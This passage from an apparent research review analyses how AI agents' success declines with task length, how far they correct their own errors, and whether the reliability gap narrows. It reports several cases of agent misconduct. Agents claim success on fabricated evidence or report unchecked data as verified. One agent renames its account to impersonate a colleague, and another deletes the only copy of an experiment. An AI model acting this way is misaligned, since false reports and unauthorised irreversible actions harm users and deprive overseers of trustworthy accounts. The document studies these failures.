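Even the clearest of these estimates describes how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones. It describes a single run only if the prefix assumption holds, and that assumption failed in the controlled experiments. Steps were harder in longer tasks, which makes the estimate of k too large. In one comparison on the chains of sums, a method that used only final results estimated k at 7.45, while the same method applied to errors within runs gave 4.20.

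The experiments cover only two fairly small open models and one family of arithmetic problems, in which the model uses no tools and gets no feedback. It is unknown whether the first hour of METR's long tasks is harder than a one-hour task. It could be, since a large software project has more files from the start. But an agent can run its code and see that something is wrong, which Qwen3-8B couldn't do.

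With modest resources, evaluators could find out whether errors compound during a run. Zhao suggests building tasks of different lengths with the same opening and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. METR's existing tasks weren't built this way, so running them more times wouldn't answer the question.

### Two weaker studies of decay

Two other papers from 2026 claim to measure how quickly agents' success declines with task length. Their data are useful but don't support their main conclusions about compounding.

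#### A constant rate that isn't constant

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four families of artificial tasks, 10,664 runs in total. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family, the curve q^n, where q is the agent's reliability per step and n is the number of steps, fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. Mittal concludes that agents decay "geometrically" at a rate set by q alone.

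The paper puts the average reliability per step at 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% for eight steps and 24% for 100 steps. But a reliability of 0.61 per step would give a success rate of about 2% over eight steps and effectively zero over 100. A 42% success rate over eight steps would need a reliability of about 0.90, and 24% over 100 steps would need about 0.986, so no single rate gives both projections. They might be averages of separate projections for each model and task. Such an average falls slowly because the easiest combinations account for most of the successes in long runs, just as easy tasks do in a success curve. In that case, the projections would describe a mixture of models and tasks rather than any particular agent.

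The results also don't fit a constant error rate on the most agent-like task, in which a model follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each step. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at 16. With a constant error rate per step, 87% at eight steps would mean 76% at 16. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at four. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models scored at or near 100% at two steps, but the paper's table shows seven.

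Accuracy per step also fell, from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal takes this as a sign of a rising hazard, but average accuracy across all runs would fall even with a constant hazard if agents did worse after their first error. If the scoring marks a step wrong for building on an earlier wrong value, the average would fall even if agents made no new errors.

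Mittal also argues that the decay comes from the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because cutting the context made success fall faster. This seems to conflict with Zhao's finding about longer inputs, and with Sinha and colleagues, who found that keeping only recent turns helped a Gemma3 model. But cutting the context also removes information that the agent may need. In the running-total task, a model needs only the latest total from the past, so removing older turns loses little. Mittal's result is a reason to be wary of deleting an agent's history, but it doesn't show that longer inputs are harmless.

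The paper's firmest result is that all seven models that succeeded in every run with two tool calls succeeded in at most a third of runs with 16. Most of those models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are several generations old.

#### Correlated errors

*Beyond pass@1* reports 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted into four groups by how long they take humans. It claims that success falls faster than q^n predicts, where q is the success rate on short tasks and n is how many times longer the task is, and it cites two models as evidence. The paper treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on long ones, but it achieved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 28.6% on medium ones, but it achieved 12.1%.

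The other models' results don't support the claim. The table uses the same rule for all ten models and adds the longest tasks, treating them as eight times as long as the short ones.

| Task group | Average success predicted by q^n | Average success observed | Models below their prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (5 to 30 minutes) | 62.1% | 59.8% | 6 of 10 |
| Long (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 45.6% | 50.5% | 2 of 10 |
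| Very long (2 hours or more) | 29.0% | 52.1% | 0 of 10 |

Even Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12.1% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 8.2%. Over the full range, success fell more slowly than q^n predicts. The multipliers favor the paper's claim, because tasks of two hours or more take people at least 24 times as long as tasks of five minutes or less.

The paper explains its supposed rapid decay by positive correlation between errors: a confused agent tends to stay confused. That may be a fair description of agents, but at a fixed error rate it would make flawless runs more common. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs are flawless. If they always occur together, so that a run has either 100 errors or none, 99% of runs are flawless. For two steps, the exact formula is

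P(both right) = (1 − e)² + c

where e is the error rate and c is the covariance of the errors, which is positive when they tend to occur together.

If the average number of errors stays the same, correlation concentrates them in fewer runs, so more runs have none. The paper's appendix correctly shows that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, but wrongly infers that fewer runs will be flawless. Its upper limit on the share of flawless runs fails even for two steps. If each step has a 10% error rate and the errors always occur together, 90% of runs are flawless, but the formula's limit is 75%.

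Success can fall faster than q^n only if the chance of a first error rises during the run or is higher throughout in longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* has some evidence for the second possibility. The share of runs that ended before completing the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. This resembles what Zhao found in the chains of sums, but the short and long tasks here are different tasks, so their first parts may differ in difficulty.

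### How much of the gap compounding explains

Errors compound most clearly when a task is a long series of exact steps and the agent gets no sign that it has gone wrong. In Mittal's study, success fell fastest when models had to follow the hidden chain of links through tool calls, and next fastest when they had to apply a series of edits to a text, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it. For the strongest models, success fell most slowly when they only had to track the value of one variable.

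The effect of task length also varies across professional work. In *Beyond pass@1*, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how many chances for error it contains, and the same 99% success rate could require quite different accuracy per step in the two fields.

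For METR's software tasks, nobody has yet shown whether a run gets riskier as it goes on. But a rising hazard wouldn't explain why the 99% horizon is so short, because for a given 50% horizon it makes the 99% horizon longer than a constant hazard would. The 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon if the hazard is constant and the same for every task, but only about eight times if the hazard rises with k = 2. METR's typical curve implies a ratio of about 200.

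Something other than compounding must account for the excess. The most likely causes are differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, occasional failures on easy tasks, and errors in the human completion times. If an agent became much better at avoiding late errors, its 50% horizon would get longer, but its 99% horizon might barely change, because that depends on how often the agent fails short tasks.

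## Whether agents catch and repair their own mistakes

Self-correction means an agent finds and repairs its own error during a run, without a person or outside check pointing it out. The agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the step that caused it, repair the work, and undo any effects the error has already had, such as an overwritten file. An agent that completes each of the four stages 90% of the time fully corrects only 66% of its errors.

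Often a failed test or an error message alerts the agent to a mistake, and the agent only has to respond. Errors that produce no signal, such as a misread date that doesn't cause any later step to fail, are much harder to catch.

### The arithmetic of repair

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability e and repairs a share r of its errors. Lasting errors then occur at a rate of e(1 − r) per step, and the chance that none remains after n steps is

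(1 − e(1 − r))^n

The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Share of errors repaired (r) | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 1 |
| 50% | 61% | 2 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 99% | 100 |

If an agent repairs a constant share r of its errors, its 50% and 99% horizons both lengthen by a factor of 1/(1 − r), so the ratio between them stays the same. Repairing 90% of errors makes both horizons ten times as long, but 99% success over 100 steps requires repairing about 99%. Self-correction narrows the gap only if agents repair a larger share of their errors on short tasks than on long ones.

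Irreversible actions limit r. If 5% of errors do permanent damage, r can't exceed 95%, and neither can the success rate over 100 steps. Delayed repair makes this worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which, at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of going wrong and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of becoming unrecoverable. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs are still recoverable after 100 steps. A 25% chance of repair at each step raises that to about 60%, and a 95% chance, the highest the model allows, raises it only to about 87%.

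Those rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* includes a safety audit of 2,518 runs that found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. The irreversible actions occurred in at most 1.9% of runs, but a 99% standard allows failure in only 1%. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The count is rough because the two language models that judged the actions disagreed more about safety than about anything else.

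### Revising an answer without feedback

In early research on self-correction, models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that reviewing lowered their accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

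Earlier papers had reported gains from revision, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the maths problems. Another reported gain came from a writing task whose first prompt left out some of the instructions. When Huang and colleagues included them all, the model scored 81.8% without revision and 75.1% with it. They concluded that models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, still lists this finding among the field's important results.

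Newer models do better at correcting themselves when they can check the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles that require setting variables to true or false so that every condition holds. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where a model has little to check its answer against. The table converts their results into the share of wrong answers each model fixed and the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones.

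| Model | Puzzles: fixed | Puzzles: broken | Expert questions: fixed | Expert questions: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on puzzles, 2.5 on questions) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Every model's overall score rose on both tests, but on the expert questions only because the models started with far more wrong answers than right ones. Many of the right answers they changed were probably guesses, since four of the five models had scored below 17%.

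#### When review does more harm than good

The balance changes as a model gets more accurate, because it has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect. If a model has accuracy a, fixes a share R of its wrong answers and breaks a share H of its right ones, review helps only when

H < R × (1 − a)/a

At 50% accuracy, double-checking raises a model's score if it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it makes wrong of the right ones. At 99% accuracy, a model that corrects half its errors must make fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers wrong to improve. So double-checking that helps a mediocre agent can hurt a very reliable one.

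Repeated review doesn't avoid this. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes a model by Liu and Meng in which each round of review fixes wrong answers at a fixed rate, R, and breaks correct ones at a fixed rate, H. Accuracy settles at R/(R + H) regardless of where it starts, so reaching 99% requires R to be at least 99 times H. At the rates in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro would level off at 37% on the expert questions and DeepSeek V3.1 at about 99% on the puzzles, though the DeepSeek figure depends on very few broken answers.

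Recent models still make false corrections. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models could tell which research recommendations hold up despite flaws in the simulator they were based on. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of two. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, an agent can make at most one lasting false correction per 10,000 steps, even if it repairs every genuine error.

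### Errors a model can fix but leaves alone

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own text, it has the knowledge and fails to use it.

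Across 14 open models without reasoning, success was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when an error appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as a user's. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of that difference. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time after its own error. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, and switching reasoning on raised it to 84%. Reasoning models in general showed little or no difference between their own errors and a user's.

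Planted errors exaggerate the problem, however. When Tsui took models' own mistakes and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The experiment doesn't show whether they missed the others because they lacked the knowledge or because they still failed to apply it.

#### What training changes

The difference between the two kinds of model probably comes from their training text. In ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that mark a change of mind. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%.

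Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of the habit. It rewards a correct final answer even after mistakes along the way, so a model can earn the reward by backtracking. But Tsui did not train any models with reinforcement learning, and the reasoning models in the comparison differ from the others in other ways too. The fine-tuning result shows that imitation alone can produce much of the effect.

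When a model visibly reconsiders its answer, it isn't always correcting it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first arriving at an answer. Over 90% of these reflections just confirmed the answer. The reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. This excludes any errors the models repaired before their first answer, when most of their self-correction may happen.

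A model that detects more of its errors may not correct more of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which used older models, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct more errors than it detects because a second attempt at the question sometimes succeeds even when the model hasn't detected the error.

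### Recovery in long runs

Agents have an advantage over models that answer questions, because they can act and see what happens. But they still miss many of their own mistakes. In the runs studied in *Locating Hidden Failures*, 30.5% of those with a mistake still succeeded, but agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of such runs. When nothing had visibly broken, they noticed it in only about one run in seven.

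Feedback seems to help agents repair their mistakes more than noticing the mistakes does. On software repair tasks, the agents' reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks. On general terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. The researchers' explanation is that failing tests and error reports guide a software agent to a fix even if it never recognises its original mistake. That makes sense, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

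The 30.5% is a rate per run, so it can't be used as r in the formula. If the six or so mistakes in each run were independent and the agent had to repair all of them, r would be about 82%. But many later mistakes follow from the first one, and some are harmless, so the true value of r could be well above or below 82%.

A second large study of terminal work gives a similar rate. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and people confirmed every label. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. If every failed run also contained an error, agents succeeded in about 27% of the runs with errors.

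In the median failed run, the decisive error came at step 7, recovery became impossible around step 12, and the first visible sign of the error appeared at about step 16, so the sign usually came too late. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place before an error message appeared at step 23.

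Signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. But agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of that difference arises because Zhao and colleagues define the point of no return as the step after which they saw no recovery. Successful recoveries were short, with a median of five steps compared with 12 for failed attempts. Agents that kept repairing the wrong problem accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after failure became certain.

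### Noticing, locating, repairing and undoing

To find out which stage fails, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, collected 619 failed runs of office and desktop tasks by six models. For each run, they restored the computer to its state at the decisive error, or up to 25 steps later, and had the same model continue. The model made three attempts from each restored state: one without help, one after being told that an earlier error existed, and one after being told the error's type and the step and application that had caused it.

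| Help given | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 23.7% | 12.0% |
| An error exists | 27.5% | 30.2% | 18.3% |
| Where the error is, and its type | 42.0% | 41.0% | 31.4% |

Knowing where the error was helped agents about three times as much as knowing only that one existed. Even with the location, the best models failed most of the tasks, so repair is a serious obstacle too. Without help, agents mainly recovered from slips such as misclicks, which show up on the next screen. They never recovered from a flawed plan unless someone told them where it had gone wrong.

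These rates understate r because the test uses only failed runs, which leaves out any errors the agent repaired on the way to success. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start, and its column covers only 27 failures.

Recovery also became rarer as more steps passed after the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 29% of the time immediately after the error and 18% of the time 20 steps later. At 25 steps, no model recovered in any of 180 cases. The agents could see only their latest 20 screenshots, so by then they could no longer see the evidence of the error, and a better memory might help. Short tasks avoid this problem, which could give them a higher r and narrow the gap. But a short task may also end before any sign of the error appears, which could lower r and widen the gap.

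Training agents on successful recoveries from mistakes helps somewhat. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on 8,577 of these recoveries raised its unaided recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.3%. A similar amount of training on error-free runs made the model better at ordinary tasks but left its recovery rate at 0.35%.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) directly measured a separate skill, undoing the effects of a mistake. The researchers took a successful run, put the computer into a wrong state partway through, and had an agent continue from there. They then replayed the remaining actions from the original run. The agent counted as having undone the damage only if those actions still completed the task, a test that also detects changes invisible on the screen. Without being asked, agents rarely tried to restore the earlier state, and EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use,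 succeeded less than 1% of the time. Explicitly asking agents to restore it raised success by 17.9 percentage points on average.

Explicit recovery has not yet clearly improved results on whole tasks. Adding it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.3% to 71.8% and lowered EvoCUA-32B's from 54.9% to 51.6%, but both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated tests. Requiring an agent to return a document to an earlier state is also stricter than most work demands, because the agent can often fix the document without doing so.

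### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues begin their November 2026 study with an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is, then copy the code and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renames its own account "Alex Turner" and sends the question to a different colleague. It spends its last 81 turns reporting that no answer has come. The run ends after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

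No error message appeared, although two screens showed evidence of the mistake. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point wouldn't have changed the account's name back or recalled the message.

The main study covers 95 other failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions. For each run, a Claude model read the full record and traced the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run and surfaced after a further 67% of it. Poor decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures. Another 26% started when an agent invented something, such as a fact or the result of a search it had never run, and 11% when an agent misread or dropped an observation.

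In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, but no response fully removed the error. A complete repair was unlikely to appear in the study, which includes only failed runs and traces only faults that carried through to the failure. The incomplete repairs are more informative. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, and then returned to the same loop.

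The annotating model also judged which safeguards could have observed and reached each fault.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
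| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to fix 35 runs. In another 56, the agent would have repeated the fault because it was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule.

These are judgments about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. No person checked the annotations for agreement. Earlier human labels of the decisive step exist for 88 of the runs, and the annotations fit them fairly well, matching in 40 and placing the fault earlier in 37. In 92 of the 95 runs the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how often mistakes like the renamed account happen.

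### Reporting success after failing

An agent that can't repair an error can still limit the damage by admitting failure, but agents often don't. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success on fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it mostly concealed failures rather than causing them. Wang and colleagues describe fabrications that did cause failures, but they count any made-up fact, whereas Zhao and colleagues count only false claims to have finished the job.

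Many silent failures involve no deception. *Locating Hidden Failures* found that the last step looked correct by itself in 84% of the failed software and terminal runs it examined. Agents also stop early because they wrongly believe they have finished, or use up their budget repeating an action. Hu and colleagues tested whether agents could recover from 86 failures of these kinds. Even agents that knew where they had gone wrong completed only two of the tasks.

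The scaffold, the program surrounding the agents, can also report a false result. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 runs by one multi-agent system and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Better self-correction by the agents wouldn't have prevented this, because they were no longer running.

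## Whether the gap narrows as models improve

A better model can complete longer tasks at every success rate and still leave the gap as wide as before. If an agent's 50% horizon goes from one hour to ten and its 80% horizon from 12 minutes to two hours, both have grown tenfold and the gap factor is still 5. The gap factor shrinks only if the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon, and it rises if the 80% horizon grows more slowly, even though both horizons are longer than before.

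### Gap factors model by model

The gap seems to be widening in METR's published figures. The table lists six models in order of release, with the gap factor for each pair of horizons and the 99% horizon that METR's curve would then imply. The figures for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from the thread by tdo. The 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 is METR's figure for the newest model in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Kwa took that model to be Opus 4.5.

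| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap factor at 80% | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 38 s |
| o3 | original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 35 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | original | about 80 min | 20 min | 4.0 | 48 s |
| GPT-5 | original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 29 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | enlarged, before March 2026 correction | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 23 s |
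| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged, before correction | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | 9 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged, after correction | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 19 s |

In the year or so between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon a little less than fivefold. By February 2026, the best agents could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, roughly the length at which the best agents had succeeded half the time a year earlier.

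The last column is harder to believe. Taken literally, it means that the length of task an agent could complete 99% of the time halved during a year of rapid progress. Nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 is worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at half-minute tasks. The implied horizon fell because the fitted curve became shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more failures on short tasks whether or not those failures occur.

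The series of comparable pairs stops there. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, so a gap factor for that model would have an unreliable numerator. As of August, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a horizon. Press coverage of the November update gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about a work week but no 80% horizon.

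### How much of the widening is real

The two rows for Opus 4.6 show the same model before and after METR fixed the regularization mistake. According to METR's March 2026 note, the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. For Opus 4.6, it also raised the 80% horizon, and the gap factor fell by a quarter. The figures for Opus 4.5 predate the fix, so its true gap factor is probably below 7.6.

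The change of suite also makes the models hard to compare. It raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, but Opus 4.5's by only about 10%, from the 4 hours 50 minutes that AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes for the original suite. When METR (2026) introduced the enlarged suite, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. That is reassuring about the horizons, but the intervals were so wide that it is little evidence about the horizons' ratio.

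Holding each model's 80% horizon fixed and moving its 50% horizon across the 95% interval gives a rough range for the gap factor. The range is 2.7 to 11 for GPT-5, 4 to 17 for Opus 4.5, and 4.5 to 57 for Opus 4.6. A constant gap factor of 5 falls within all three ranges. The ranges are rough because errors in the two horizons are related, as an unusually hard set of tasks would lower both.

The six models attempted largely the same tasks, so the rising trend across them may not be better evidence than any one model's result. If the estimates of how long people need were wrong for a few long tasks, the gap would widen for every strong model at once. According to Cotra, METR's data contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably. Results like these flatten the top model's curve, and they flatten it too much if some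 of the 14 would take a person less than eight hours.

The low starting point is also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long, but that there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. It suggests that Anthropic may have been limiting the model's dangerous hacking skills at the time. If so, those failures made the model's curve too steep and its gap factor too small.

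The gap factor for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the fitting method. On the same runs, METR's standard fit gives 10.3, while Barry's alternatives give 9.9 with a Weibull curve, 6.0 after a correction for noisy human times, and 5.2 if all models share one slope. The last two are close to the typical value for METR's older models. The widening from 4 to 10 could therefore be mostly an artefact of the fitting method, though the data don't rule out a real increase.

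#### A wider gap can come from progress

If an agent starts to solve very long tasks that it used to fail, its fitted curve becomes shallower and its gap factor grows, even if it is no less reliable on short tasks.

People also have a large gap factor by this measure. A log-logistic curve through the success rates of METR's human testers at an hour and a half and at 12 hours has an 80% gap factor of at least 8. A commenter on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the slopes of language models were approaching the human slope and that Claude 4.5 had basically reached it, although it was a bit less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks. If that is right, a rising gap factor means that agents' results are becoming more like people's. But the human curve is a poor target because it combines testers of different ability, some of whom gave up early.

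The same slopes explain why *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* found much faster growth in a horizon defined by human success rates. That horizon is the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. When the two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in slope moves the crossing a long way. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a steepness b of 0.67, and an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours. The curves cross at about 167 hours if the agent's steepness is 0.9, and at more than 2 trillion hours if it is 0.7. The faster growth is therefore weak evidence that agents are becoming reliable.

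### One slope for every model

On METR's curve, the gap factor at any given success rate depends only on the steepness b. METR's standard fit estimates a separate b for each model, so gap factors can rise or fall from one model to the next, but these estimates are too noisy to settle whether the gap is narrowing. Fitting one b to all models can't settle it either, because a shared b forces the gap factor to stay constant and the horizons at every success rate to double at the same rate.

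The choice of slope has a large effect at 99%. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 99% horizon of about two minutes. Applying the same slope to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes gives a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds. The implied 99% horizon therefore grew more than eightfold over the year with the shared slope, but halved without it.

The limited evidence favors the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Three of their 12 measures score the 80% horizon directly, and the shared slope did better on all three. It did worse on only one of the 12, a measure of the 50% horizon that gives every task equal weight.

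Better predictions don't prove that the slopes are equal. For 26 AI systems, the standard fit estimates 52 numbers and the shared-slope fit only 27. Estimating fewer numbers reduces noise, so the shared-slope fit could predict better even if the true slopes were drifting slowly. A fairer test would add one number that lets the slope change smoothly with a model's overall ability, and check whether predictions improve. The Weibull fits that led Ord to withdraw his half-life model offer some independent support for a stable gap. In those fits, larger models had lower hazards, but the shape parameter k, which sets the gap factor on a Weibull curve, showed no link to model size.

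#### A shared slope with a changing gap

The gap factor can change even with a shared slope if difficulty doesn't rise steadily with human time. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian describe, between two and 30 minutes, would have this effect.

In a simplified case, suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time human time doubles, except between two and 30 minutes, where it stays constant. Suppose also that tasks at an agent's 99% horizon are always six units easier than tasks at its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, halving it five times lowers difficulty by five units and reaches 30 minutes. Difficulty doesn't fall again until tasks are shorter than two minutes, so the sixth unit comes from halving two minutes to one. The 99% horizon is therefore one minute, and the gap factor is 960.

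When the 50% horizon doubles to 32 hours, all six halvings fit above the stretch, so the 99% horizon jumps to 30 minutes and the gap factor falls to 64. Years earlier, when the 50% horizon crossed the stretch, the gap factor would have risen from 64 to 960 in the same way.

METR's tasks aren't completely flat in that range, so any real jump would be smaller and more gradual. Still, someone who saw the 99% gap factor fall sharply could mistake a quirk of the task suite for a breakthrough in reliability. The stretch may already have affected the 80% figures. For o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, 50% horizons range from 80 to 137 minutes, but all three 80% horizons are between 20 and 25 minutes. The stretch doesn't directly explain the large gap factor of Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is already over 30 minutes.

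### The Princeton reliability study

Testing models repeatedly on the same tasks avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on human completion times or a fitted curve. Rabanser and colleagues first posted their reliability study in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

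Each model attempted 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench. The GAIA questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had already found errors in 24 of them.

| Part of reliability | How the team measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task, comparing results, actions and resources used | Results still vary between runs, with little improvement |
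| Robustness | Five rewordings of each task, altered data formats, and simulated tool faults; scored as accuracy relative to normal conditions | Near the maximum for faults and formats; modest gains on rewordings |
| Predictability | Agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Average confidence is closer to actual success; ability to pick out its own failures improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA |
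| Safety | GPT-4o looks for broken rules and rates the harm | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. No company's models stood apart from the others'.

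The researchers suggest that tau-bench's fixed set of tools and rules makes consistent behavior easier. A reworded request on tau-bench still leads to one of a few valid actions. On GAIA, it can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the difference. Much unsupervised work is closer to GAIA in this respect.

#### What the scores can and can't separate

Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. That holds for mediocre agents but not for very good ones. Their score for consistent results is the average over tasks of

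(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. For an agent with average accuracy a, the score can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 70% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1. At 95%, it must be at least 0.81, and at 99% at least 0.96. An agent that reached 99% accuracy on these tasks would have to be consistent on them too.

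Progress can also lower the consistency score. When an agent goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. If it later solves the task every time, the score returns to 1. Slow improvement in consistency is therefore partly to be expected while models are learning to do tasks they used to fail. It doesn't show that training has neglected reliability, though it may have.

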